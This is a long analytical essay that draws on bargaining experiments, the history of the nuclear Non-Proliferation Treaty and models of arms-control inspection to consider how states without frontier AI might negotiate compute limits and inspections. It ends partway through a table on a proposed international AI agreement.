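Competition can reduce the damage from hidden information. *(Non)exclusive Contracting under Adverse Selection* reports an experiment in which one side of a market designed contracts for customers with private information. When that information concerned only the customers' valuations, competition led to efficient trades. When it also affected the profits of the side designing the contracts, the market largely excluded one type of customer. Inspections could resemble the second case if the states most reluctant to admit inspectors also have the most to hide.

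None of these experiments tests the veto bloc directly, so the prediction that it can force a leading power to concede more rests mainly on theory.

### Sharing a burden

Under a compute limit, states have a loss to divide as well as a gain. In *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses*, Kim and Lim (2024) studied how 271 students in Hong Kong divided losses in groups of three or five. Each student started with 400 tokens, and the group had to divide a loss of 50 tokens per member. A randomly chosen member proposed a division and everyone voted. If the proposal failed, the loss grew by 20% and the group tried again with another randomly chosen proposer.

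If a vote fails in a group of three, the loss grows to 120% of the original total and any member could end up with it, so each member's expected loss is 40% of the original total. Anyone offered a smaller share of the loss should therefore vote yes. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote and can avoid any loss. In theory, the split between the other two can range from 40–60 to one of them bearing all of it.

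In groups of three, the students chose the harshest version and put almost the entire loss on one member. In groups of five, 62% of the proposals that passed in the last five periods put nearly all of it on one member, and another 27% put it on two. Proposals needed only three of the five votes but usually got about four, because proposers spared more people to make approval safer.

Unanimity spread the loss much more evenly. In groups of three, proposers took on about 27 percentage points more of it than they did under majority rule, which was also more than the theory predicted. Agreement took longer, but by the end groups still needed fewer than 1.5 rounds on average. A state that expects to have little influence in a bloc should therefore be wary of letting a majority decide who must shut down computing sites.

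Kim and Lim warn that their game does not limit how much of the burden one player can carry. In climate policy, no single country could cut emissions enough to meet a global target, however the others voted. The students also could not leave the group, whereas a government asked to take on nearly everyone's share of a compute limit could refuse to sign.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied another difficulty, uncertainty, in a 2012 experiment on climate negotiations. Groups of ten students could each contribute money towards a joint target, and everyone suffered a large loss if the group fell short. They could announce non-binding proposals and pledges beforehand. Most groups reached the target when they knew what it was, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But cooperation collapsed when the target itself was uncertain.

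A hypothetical compute treaty shows why. Suppose ten states can each give up 10 units of compute, and each would lose the equivalent of 50 units in a disaster. If they know that a total cut of 100 is just enough to prevent the disaster, a state that expects the others to comply would save 10 units by cheating but lose 50. But if the necessary cut could be anywhere between 50 and 150, with every value equally likely, cheating raises the chance of disaster by only ten percentage points. The state then expects to save 10 units and lose 5, so it cheats, even though its cut would have been worth 50 units to the group.

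Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, so AI negotiators are in the harder situation. They can write an exact limit into a treaty, but that alone would not restore the incentive to comply. The penalty for crossing the limit would also have to outweigh the gain from cheating.

### What students can tell us about governments

The sums at stake were small. Buyers in London earned £19 on average and sellers £22 for sessions of two hours or more, participants in Copenhagen earned €19, and those in Hong Kong about $26. Ministries with more at stake would not necessarily behave more like the models. Normann and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, concerns about fairness could keep people from reaching the predicted outcome even when stakes were high.

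They also tried to measure how much of the sellers' behaviour fairness explained in their own experiment. Sellers with constant costs of 20 refused 59 bids above that cost, averaging about 29, which looks like resentment of a poor deal. Yet across all versions of the experiment, a preference for fairness explained much less of the sellers' unprofitable decisions than other factors did, which could include miscalculation and attempts to influence later bids. Governments employ people to avoid miscalculation, so they may behave more as the models predict, but they also have to satisfy parliaments and voters, who may have strong views about unfair treatment.

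The experiments are most useful for showing which rules matter. Researchers assigned the roles and conditions, which avoids the problem that real states choose whether to join a coalition. Landeo adds that companies usually negotiate contracts in private, which makes it hard to see why a deal succeeded or failed, and the same is true of governments. So it is reasonable to expect communication to help a bloc and one-at-a-time offers to harm it. The percentages are much less likely to apply to real negotiations, since they depend on the payoffs the researchers chose.

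The largest difference is that states have to deal with each other again after a negotiation. In the London, Copenhagen and Hong Kong experiments, the researchers repeatedly shuffled anonymous players into new groups (in London, specifically to prevent reputations from forming), so a buyer who betrayed a partner did not have to face that partner afterwards. Their continuing relations should make states more loyal to a bloc than the students were. But a seller in these games could only offer money, while a leading power can also threaten a state's trade or defence. The experiments don't show how long a bloc would hold together under such threats.

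## What non-nuclear states obtained in the nuclear non-proliferation negotiations

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union asked nearly every other state to give up nuclear weapons for good. Governments negotiated the resulting Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) from 1965 to 1968, and it came into force in 1970. The treaty allows only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to have nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industries.

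These governments had to deal with one another after the negotiations, unlike the students in the experiments. Some pressed common demands, some made separate deals with a superpower, and some did both. Several were also hiding weapons research.

### How the treaty took shape

The superpowers began with rival drafts in 1965. The United States wanted to keep open the option of its NATO allies sharing in a nuclear force, while the Soviet Union wanted to prevent West Germany from gaining control of nuclear weapons. In late 1966 they agreed on wording that banned giving weapons to allies but let American weapons stay in Western Europe under American control. On 24 August 1967 they presented identical drafts, with only the inspection article left blank.

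Most of the bargaining took place in Geneva, in an eighteen-country disarmament committee that the two superpowers had set up in 1961 and chaired together. A State Department history lists its members as five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight non-aligned ones: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France refused to attend. The other governments could amend the superpowers' text but did not write their own.

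In a joint memorandum of September 1965, the eight non-aligned states asked for a treaty tied to real steps to halt the arms race and reduce existing arsenals. Two months later, the UN General Assembly adopted their principle that nuclear and non-nuclear powers should carry balanced obligations. But the drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the non-binding preamble.

Before the committee had reached a verdict, the State Department sent its *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), dated the day the drafts appeared, to American embassies across Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East, with an explanation of the text and a request for support. The mailing list omits all eight non-aligned members of the committee, whose delegates the Americans could approach in Geneva.

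In September 1967 Mexico proposed turning several of the non-aligned demands into binding articles. It wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith, advanced states to share peaceful nuclear technology, and all members to benefit from nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which many experts then thought promising. It also wanted to protect the right to form regional nuclear-free zones. Mexico had just led the talks on the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a treaty for such a zone in Latin America, so it had already given up nuclear weapons and could not threaten to build them.

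The superpowers accepted all four ideas but weakened the most important one. Mexico's proposed disarmament article listed a test ban, an end to weapons production and the elimination of stockpiles, but the final Article VI obliges members only to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures". American negotiators had their own reasons to make concessions. According to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, they knew that non-nuclear states feared permanent second-class status, and they wanted a treaty that looked more balanced.

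Mexico pressed again for changes when the draft treaty reached the United Nations in spring 1968. According to Hunt's *The Nuclear Club*, Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Alfonso García Robles, told delegates that the draft needed revision to win a commanding majority. This put real pressure on the negotiations because Latin American and African states had dominated the General Assembly since 1965. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* shows that the United States tried to prevent the changes and partly failed. The final text has stronger wording on sharing technology, including a reference to the needs of developing areas.

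West Germany and Italy applied pressure mainly through their alliance with Washington. They wanted freedom for their civilian nuclear industries, inspections by the European agency Euratom and a treaty that did not last forever. The 1967 drafts had no end date, but the January 1968 version had an initial term of 25 years. Both countries signed in 1969 and waited until 1975 to ratify, after Euratom had settled its inspection terms. Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. Ratification gave these states a valuable second chance to bargain, because a treaty without West Germany would have been nearly worthless to Moscow.

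### What they won and what the superpowers refused

| Demand | Prominent supporters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear technology | Mexico, Italy, West Germany | Won: a right to use it and a general duty to share it |
| Disarmament | The eight non-aligned states | Partly won: a duty to negotiate, with no list of steps and no deadline |
| Regular reviews | Sweden and others | Won: a conference every five years if a majority wants one |
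| A limited term | Italy, West Germany | Won: 25 years, followed by a decision on extension |
| A binding promise of protection from nuclear attack | Egypt, India, Nigeria, Romania | Refused: a Security Council resolution instead |
| The right to own peaceful nuclear explosives | Brazil, India | Refused: access to explosions carried out by nuclear powers |

The technology article was worth less than it seems. Dane Swango, a political scientist whose work is discussed in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), finds that the United States promised only to continue its existing policy. It could also keep helping states outside the treaty, so the promise gave them little reason to join. Nuclear assistance appealed mostly to states that had no nuclear technology, which were not the ones Washington worried about.

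The non-nuclear states may also have got more than the United States realised it was giving. The treaty lets them enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, although both processes can also produce material for a bomb. A State Department analyst warned at the time that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then withdraw from the treaty. Jane Vaynman, one of the reviewers, explains that American officials thought tighter limits were not worth the political difficulty because they overestimated how hard it was to build the centrifuges that enrich uranium. A British warning did not change their minds.

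The refusal of security guarantees left the non-aligned states worst off. The Security Council resolution promised immediate action if a nuclear power attacked or threatened them, but every nuclear power on the council could veto that action. Hunt quotes an Indian journalist who saw that the treaty would divide the world into the nuclear powers, the allies they protected, and states with neither weapons nor a guarantee.

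The eight had common demands but were not a bloc in the earlier models' sense, because they had not agreed to refuse together. They also had no veto. The treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states, so most signatories could replace one another. Many states also wanted the treaty for its own sake. Hunt points out that most of the 124 countries at the UN had little prospect of building a bomb and hoped that the superpowers would restrain their stronger neighbours. These countries could hardly threaten to vote against the treaty. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Mexico soon signed, while India and Brazil stayed out.

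Non-nuclear states improved the treaty text by making joint demands, and they gave up very little to do so. They did not win anything the superpowers strongly opposed.

### What became of the disarmament promise

Members disagreed about Article VI from the first review conference in 1975. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, the nuclear powers and most of their allies wanted to discuss wider membership and stronger inspections, while most non-aligned and neutral states wanted to examine critically how members had carried out the treaty. The non-aligned states could complain every five years but could not impose a penalty, and leaving the treaty would have freed their own neighbours to arm.

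The treaty's 25-year term gave non-nuclear states strong leverage once, in 1995, when a majority of members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Some non-aligned states preferred further fixed periods, which would have let them threaten again to end the treaty. But South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own weapons, supported an indefinite extension, and more than 100 states sponsored a Canadian proposal for it. The opponents could no longer win a vote, so the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without holding one.

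In return, the nuclear powers made political commitments to ban all nuclear tests by 1996, hold early talks on ending the production of material for weapons, and make further efforts to reduce their arsenals. Arab states obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force. Talks on weapons material have made almost no progress, and the zone proposed for the Middle East has not been established. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

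Nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended, and it is hard to show that Article VI caused them. The trend has since worsened. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* reports that China and Russia have modernised and expanded their nuclear programmes. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

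Many non-nuclear states went on to write a treaty of their own, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021. *Durable institution under fire?* traces it to their frustration with the nuclear powers over Article VI, which covers disarmament. No nuclear-armed state has joined the new treaty. Miller (2024) adds that the broken promise to disarm may encourage some states to seek nuclear weapons themselves.

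The non-nuclear states made their commitment permanent in 1995 in return for promises that nobody could enforce. Renewing it for another fixed term would have kept some pressure on the nuclear powers, but it would also have endangered a treaty that most members valued.

### Guarantees and threats for allies

Allies of the superpowers had military protection, which no amendment provided. Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) recounts how Washington persuaded its allies to rely on American protection instead of building their own nuclear weapons. It stationed nuclear weapons on their territory, certified their pilots to deliver them and created forums where they could discuss nuclear policy. Most of these alliances were older than the NPT, so allies that signed were often keeping protection they already had.

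Sweden had no such alliance but had a weapons programme. In 1963 its prime minister told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly and easily, but did not want to and hoped an agreement between the great powers would make them unnecessary. Admitting this reluctance removed most of the threat's bargaining value. Sweden got a treaty that restrained West Germany, which was its main concern, but no security guarantee of its own.

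In the early 1970s South Korea was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon and arranged to buy a plant from France that could separate plutonium. When the United States found out, it threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its forces in South Korea. South Korea gave up the plant in 1976. President Park Chung-hee had also warned publicly in 1975 that the country would need its own weapons if it lost American protection. The episode may have made the United States more careful to reassure South Korea, but South Korea mainly obtained a promise to keep troops it already had. Even that promise looked doubtful a year later, when President Carter announced plans to withdraw American ground forces. He later suspended the plans.

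Taiwan did worse. In 1976 and 1977 the United States made it stop work on separating plutonium, but Taiwan continued in secret until a senior nuclear scientist defected with evidence in 1988. Washington then made it shut down a research reactor. Taiwan received no new guarantee, and the United States had already ended their defence treaty in 1980.

In these two cases secrecy gained time but not better terms. A hidden programme cannot strengthen a state's bargaining position until the other side at least suspects it exists, and by then the other side also has a reason to punish the state. In Bas and Coe's model, a state that cannot see a rival's weapons programme clearly and has no deal with the rival watches until success seems imminent and then attacks, sometimes by mistake. The United States was not going to bomb its allies, but it could withhold fuel and protection.

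Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a state caught breaking the rules is more likely to comply if it can deny ever having broken them. Since nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, a government can present a retreat as a change in energy policy and avoid humiliation at home.

America's allies might have resisted more successfully if they had acted together. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete set of nuclear facilities, including enrichment and plutonium separation plants. Washington objected. Other European suppliers had similar grievances about American pressure and considered opposing it jointly, but never managed to. West Germany refused to cancel the deal, but it slowed down and never fully went ahead. Vaynman says it is unclear how far Washington deliberately kept its allies apart.

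Brazil and Argentina were more successful. The two rivals gradually opened their nuclear programmes to each other and reassured outsiders, while rejecting American interference. They depended on the United States for their security much less than West Germany did, which may explain why they were more successful.

### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and fewer than 100 in Belarus. Moscow controlled the launch codes. All three states agreed in 1992 to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. Belarus joined in 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994.

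Ukraine held out longest. Other governments could not be sure how soon it might gain control of the missiles, or whether its parliament would really refuse to give them up. In November 1993, the parliament approved disarmament only with extensive conditions. Two months later, the United States and Russia agreed to better terms for Ukraine, including fuel for its reactors, relief from some debts to Russia and American money for dismantling the weapons.

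By delaying, Ukraine also gained leverage as the last state to join, as in the collective hold-up model. Russia had refused to bring the START I arms reduction treaty into force until all three states joined the NPT. Once the other two had joined, Ukraine alone was holding up a treaty that both the United States and Russia wanted.

Yet holding out did not win Ukraine a military guarantee. In Budapest in December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia gave Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan the same assurances. They promised to respect the three states' borders and not to use force against them, but they did not promise to defend them. Ukraine's uncertain intentions had helped it obtain more fuel and money, which Washington could easily supply. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Miller counts Ukraine among the cases that have made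 the United States a less trusted partner in such bargains.

### India's deal from outside the treaty

India rejected the NPT as discriminatory. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and nuclear weapons in 1998. For decades most suppliers limited their nuclear trade with it. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to end this isolation.

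India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection and to continue its voluntary halt on nuclear testing. It kept the other eight for military use and did not have to join the NPT or stop making material for weapons, so it never had to disclose how much of that material it had. But this secrecy explains little of India's success. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti attributes the change in American policy to more urgent strategic priorities after the attacks of September 2001. India's growing market and its position as a counterweight to China were also public knowledge.

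The final step required the consent of all 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear exports. In September 2008 a few smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, held out despite heavy American pressure. Each could have blocked the step, but together they won only a modest concession. India publicly reaffirmed its halt on nuclear testing, but they did not obtain a rule that would automatically end trade if India tested again.

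India got good terms by waiting 34 years after its first test and becoming too useful to exclude. States that had agreed in 1968 to forgo nuclear weapons could reasonably complain that India had kept its weapons and still gained much of the civilian nuclear trade they had received in return.

Separate guarantees may be getting harder to obtain. Bell et al. (2023) argue that the United States will have to offer more in future non-proliferation deals and will find them harder to uphold. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, describes how Washington has been re-examining its practice of protecting allies in exchange for their nuclear restraint since the first Trump administration. Dalton (2026) agrees that alliances are becoming more transactional, but calls it wishful thinking to expect nuclear weapons to solve the allies' security problems.

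### Three groups of states

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, sorts states by compliance cost, as Thompson and Verdier's model later did. Mexico, Peru and Senegal had low costs and joined on the treaty's terms alone. South Korea and the NATO allies had intermediate costs and also needed security guarantees or threats. India, Pakistan and Israel had costs that were too high, so the nuclear powers left them out and penalised them.

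In the model, every state has one local rival, and a state loses most if it disarms and its rival does not. The nuclear powers reward states that join, sanction those that stay out and penalize those caught cheating. Suppose a state loses 10 if only its rival is armed, 4 by building weapons and 1 from the sanction. If the rival arms, the state loses 5 by arming too and 10 by complying, so it needs a reward of 5 to join.

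It must also have no reason to join and cheat. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be 7. If they catch three-quarters, 3 is enough. A harsher sanction for staying out reduces the reward the nuclear powers have to offer, but also requires a harsher penalty for cheating, because a cheat then has a smaller reward to lose. If the sanction rose from 1 to 3, the reward would fall from 5 to 3, while the penalty needed when inspectors catch half of all cheats would rise from 7 to 9.

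Verdier tests the argument using the dates when countries ratified the NPT, up to 2002. The main analysis covers 157 countries, of which 151 ratified. The table shows how different characteristics affected the rate of ratification among countries that had not yet ratified.

| Characteristic | Estimated change in rate |
|---|---|
| Long-running military rivalry | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
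| Further effect if the guarantee came through the Rio Pact | −57% |
| Income per person one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation above average | −23% |
| US aid per person one standard deviation above average | +4% |

Most of this fits the theory. States with dangerous neighbours had more to lose by disarming, and large, rich ones could more easily afford a bomb. Guarantees mattered far more than aid. But the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, is a serious exception. Its members ratified about a quarter more slowly than states with no guarantee. Before Verdier controlled for the pact, neither rivalries nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect. Verdier has no ready explanation, but the Treaty of Tlatelolco may already have given these countries a regional alternative.

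The estimates also cannot show that the United States and the Soviet Union obtained signatures by offering security guarantees. NATO members had such guarantees long before 1968, and might have signed quickly even without them because they trusted the United States.

The model's main weakness for the present question is its assumption that everyone knows every state's compliance cost. Verdier makes this assumption to keep the focus on the choice between treaties and deals. If costs were secret, Mexico could have posed as a reluctant state to obtain a guarantee. Thompson and Verdier later predicted that private information would favour uniform terms, yet the superpowers made many separate deals. Perhaps they knew enough about their own allies to tell real reluctance from pretence, as the American discoveries in South Korea and Taiwan suggest.

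Competition between suppliers also helped states outside the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting for thirteen years after 1977, as France, West Germany and others competed to sell nuclear plants. Verdier finds that countries ratified the treaty at about half the usual rate from 1977 to 1991. The states most eager to join had already done so, which may partly explain the drop. But states have less to fear from staying outside the treaty when suppliers do not act together.

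O'Mahoney (2020) notes that several significant states ratified the treaty in the two years after India's 1974 nuclear test. The test should have made the treaty less attractive, since it showed that states outside it could still get the bomb.

### A bargain or a cartel

Diplomats disagreed about the treaty's purpose even before it was signed. In April 1968 the American ambassador to the UN presented it as a bargain in which non-nuclear states would gain technology and progress on disarmament. On the afternoon of the same day, the Soviet deputy foreign minister said its main purpose was to close every route to nuclear weapons. Scholars have since disagreed about whether the treaty was a "grand bargain" or a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else.

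Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two views in a formal model. Most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. A few would still build weapons unless stopped. The superpowers can stop them only if such states are rare and the superpowers act together. If they did not act together, each could exploit the other's restraint by helping its own client states to arm.

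Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers came to see that they needed to cooperate after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became more difficult allies. They document private understandings during the negotiations and find that data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules support their predictions. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

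Nuti doubts this explanation of the superpowers' motives, and thinks both became more cautious because each could now destroy the other, and that Moscow's main concern was always Germany. A Soviet diplomat said privately that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one could lead to world war. When India tested its device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India could help to balance China. The United States likewise set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both superpowers enforced the rules selectively and tolerated more from states they needed.

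Collusion between the superpowers greatly weakens a non-nuclear state's outside option, because a country that dislikes an American offer cannot turn to the Soviet Union if the Soviet Union wants the same thing. This probably limited the eight non-aligned states more than their own disagreements did, since they faced a single text that both superpowers backed. The grand-bargain view is partly right, because the superpowers needed most states to comply willingly and made real but limited concessions to win them over.

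### Where the comparison with AI fails

The United States and China compete to sell AI models and recruit partners rather than colluding in this way, so a non-leading state can still play one against the other. The nuclear record suggests that this leverage would shrink if Washington and Beijing agreed on compute limits and presented a joint text. In a review of Coe and Vaynman, the political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether China would share the Soviet Union's interest in working with the United States to enforce non-proliferation. The same doubt applies to AI.

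States without frontier AI also have different things to offer than the non-nuclear states did. Sweden, West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons, so their restraint was valuable in itself. Few governments today could threaten to build a frontier AI system, and the assets they can offer instead leave them more exposed to competition from other states or to retaliation.

States without frontier AI also want different things from what non-nuclear states wanted. Most states did not need nuclear weapons to run a power station, so negotiators could try to separate civilian technology from military technology. With AI, the same model may help both a hospital and an attacker. A promise of access to civilian AI could therefore be worth more than Article IV's promise of civilian nuclear technology, but a leading power would find it harder to give. In addition, private companies own most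 frontier models, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons.

Above all, the nuclear negotiations moved more slowly than bargaining over AI chips can. West Germany could wait six years between signing and ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India could wait decades for a better offer.

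## Inspection terms in arms control and in proposals for AI

States that gave up nuclear weapons also had to let inspectors into their nuclear industries, and some took years to agree on the terms. Inspection is a separate bargain because a visit that proves a state is complying may also expose things it has good reason to hide.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states, a host that could arm in secret and a monitor that wants to prevent it. In each round, the monitor either takes costly action, such as an attack or a build-up of its own forces, or offers to settle their dispute. The host decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm. If the host arms, the monitor may notice, and inspectors make this more likely. Under an arms control deal, the monitor makes more generous offers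 as long as it sees no cheating.

Suppose the two states have 100 to divide. Without a deal they end up in conflict, which leaves the monitor with 50 and the host with 30 and destroys the other 20. The host can spend 2 on a secret attempt to build a weapon, with a 20% chance of success, and success would raise its payoff from 30 to 90. An attempt therefore gains it 10 on average. The monitor can offer at most the 20 that a deal saves as a reward for good behaviour. The host loses this reward if the weapon works, since everyone then knows about it, or if the monitor catches it trying. The host stops gaining from cheating once the monitor detects at least 37.5% of attempts.

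If satellites and spies can detect that many, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If they detect only 20%, inspectors could raise the figure, but they might also learn where the host's forces are and how weak they are, which would help the monitor in a conflict. The host can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 40 to it on average, so a deal can give the monitor at most 60. If the inspectors' discoveries let the monitor expect more than 60 from a conflict, no division of the 100 satisfies both sides.

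The table shows how the result depends on what inspectors reveal.

| Payoff in a conflict that shifts from host to monitor for every extra 10 points of detection | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest rate the host can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 43% | 70% |
| 4 | 55% | 45% |

The lowest rate rises because a host in a weaker position has more to gain from a new weapon. In the last row, inspections that would deter cheating are too dangerous for the host, so there is no deal. In the first row, the inspectors learn nothing else of value, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible in that case, however tempting it is to cheat. They conclude that arms control is rare mainly because inspections reveal too much, rather than because states distrust each other. In an appendix, they find similar results when both states can arm.

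The historical cases fit the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

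Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An AI power could make the same mistake about a state that refused inspections in order to protect military files.

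In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method, a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

These cases are persuasive illustrations, but Coe and Vaynman already knew the outcomes when they chose them and judged how much inspections would have revealed. The three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of inspections may not have caused all of that spending. A change of leadership is another possible explanation for the 1987 treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and according to New Books Network's page on Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026),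 uncertainty after such a change can make arms control possible.

### Weaker states as hosts and monitors

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the problem by inspecting the host and reporting only whether it had complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret. Several times, states without nuclear weapons have offered to act as the third party or tried to change how others inspected them.

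**Euratom.** The NPT lets non-nuclear states negotiate inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) individually or together. Euratom already had its own inspectors, and its members wanted the IAEA to rely on those inspectors as far as possible. According to the *Agreement on Safeguards Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1973), the European Community's Council of Ministers authorised joint negotiations in December 1971. Seven states signed the joint agreement in April 1973. Fischer, in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, notes that Denmark and Ireland had made separate agreements before they joined the Community and came under the joint one.

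The IAEA agreed to work alongside Euratom's inspectors but kept the right to take its own measurements. Reuters (1973) reported that the Community's seven non-nuclear states would have to send monthly reports, while its two nuclear powers, Britain and France, were exempt. Japan then insisted on treatment as good as Euratom's for its own national inspectors and largely got it, so joint negotiation also helped a state outside the bloc.

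Industrial states, including West Germany and Japan, pressed for a general rule that routine inspectors could visit only agreed points in declared facilities. The rule protected their commercial secrets but made cheating easier. In the 1980s, Iraq carried out secret weapons work at a site that IAEA inspectors regularly visited.

In 1976, the Geneva disarmament committee accepted a Swedish proposal for a group of scientists to study how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear tests. Swedes chaired the group for twenty years. Member states offered data from their own earthquake stations, and the group ran worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. At first, governments exchanged little more than the time and strength of each signal, partly because the Soviet Union was reluctant to share full recordings. In later trials they exchanged the full recordings.

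The group had no power to stop nuclear tests, but the 1996 test ban treaty adopted much of its design. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations, whose data go to every member that wants them. Most of the stations are running even though the treaty is not in force, and they have detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests. Small states could contribute a great deal because the technical work came long before the political agreement, and because a distant seismic station reveals little about a country apart from its explosions.

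In the mid-1980s, the Six-Nation Initiative (Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania) offered to monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. In 1986 the six proposed sending their own experts to the two countries' test sites and also using stations on their own territory. The Soviet Union, which had already suspended its tests, welcomed the offer. The offer addressed distrust between the two powers, but the United States rejected it because it wanted to keep testing, so the six never set up stations at the test sites. That summer a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, installed instruments near the main Soviet site by agreement with Soviet scientists.

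**Warhead verification.** From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how a state without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another had dismantled a warhead. The NPT forbids Britain to help Norway build a bomb, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors learn the warhead's design. In a 2009 exercise the countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and using a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead. They also developed a device that measures radiation from a closed container and displays only a green or red light.

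The project showed that non-nuclear states can do useful inspection work without learning weapon secrets. It did not fully resolve how inspectors can know that the host has not tampered with the device, or that the object in the container was a real warhead to begin with.

### When monitors hide what they find

A monitor that detects a violation may not tell other states. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) models an enforcer that discovers a violation and decides whether to reveal it. The enforcer reveals the violation if publicity would make the violator stop, but does better to keep quiet if the violator will not stop and others would respond by breaking the rules too.

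They test this on thirteen secret nuclear programmes that the United States knew about. Washington concealed what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq before 1990. In all five, it thought that the state was unlikely to give up its programme and that other states might respond by seeking weapons. In the other eight, it shared its information with other governments or the public.

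Israel is the best-documented case. By 1969 American intelligence had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. In September of that year, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep this secret. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had written that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that the news would discourage other countries from joining the NPT. West Germany and Japan had not yet signed, so they were deciding whether to forgo nuclear weapons without knowing what Washington knew about Israel's.

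All thirteen cases match the prediction, but Carnegie and Carson concede that other motives could also explain the silence about Pakistan. They also define a violation broadly, as any attempt to get nuclear weapons after the NPT took shape. Most of the five states had not joined the treaty, so the United States was mainly hiding threats to the treaty's success rather than breaches of it.

Concealment can also weaken an agreement, because members that know it happens will suspect violations even when nobody has reported any. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation with less freedom to withhold information might help. Non-leading states could reduce the risk further by insisting on the right to receive inspection data themselves, which members of the test ban treaty have.

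### What AI inspections would reveal

AI is hard to inspect. The same chips can serve a hospital and an intelligence agency on the same day. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is most difficult when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is widespread in both sectors. Inspectors then have to look closely, and they see a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement.

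The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The researchers offer its text as an illustration, and no government has adopted it. The agreement would require three main kinds of disclosure.

| Measure | What the host must provide | What else this could reveal |
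|---|---|---|
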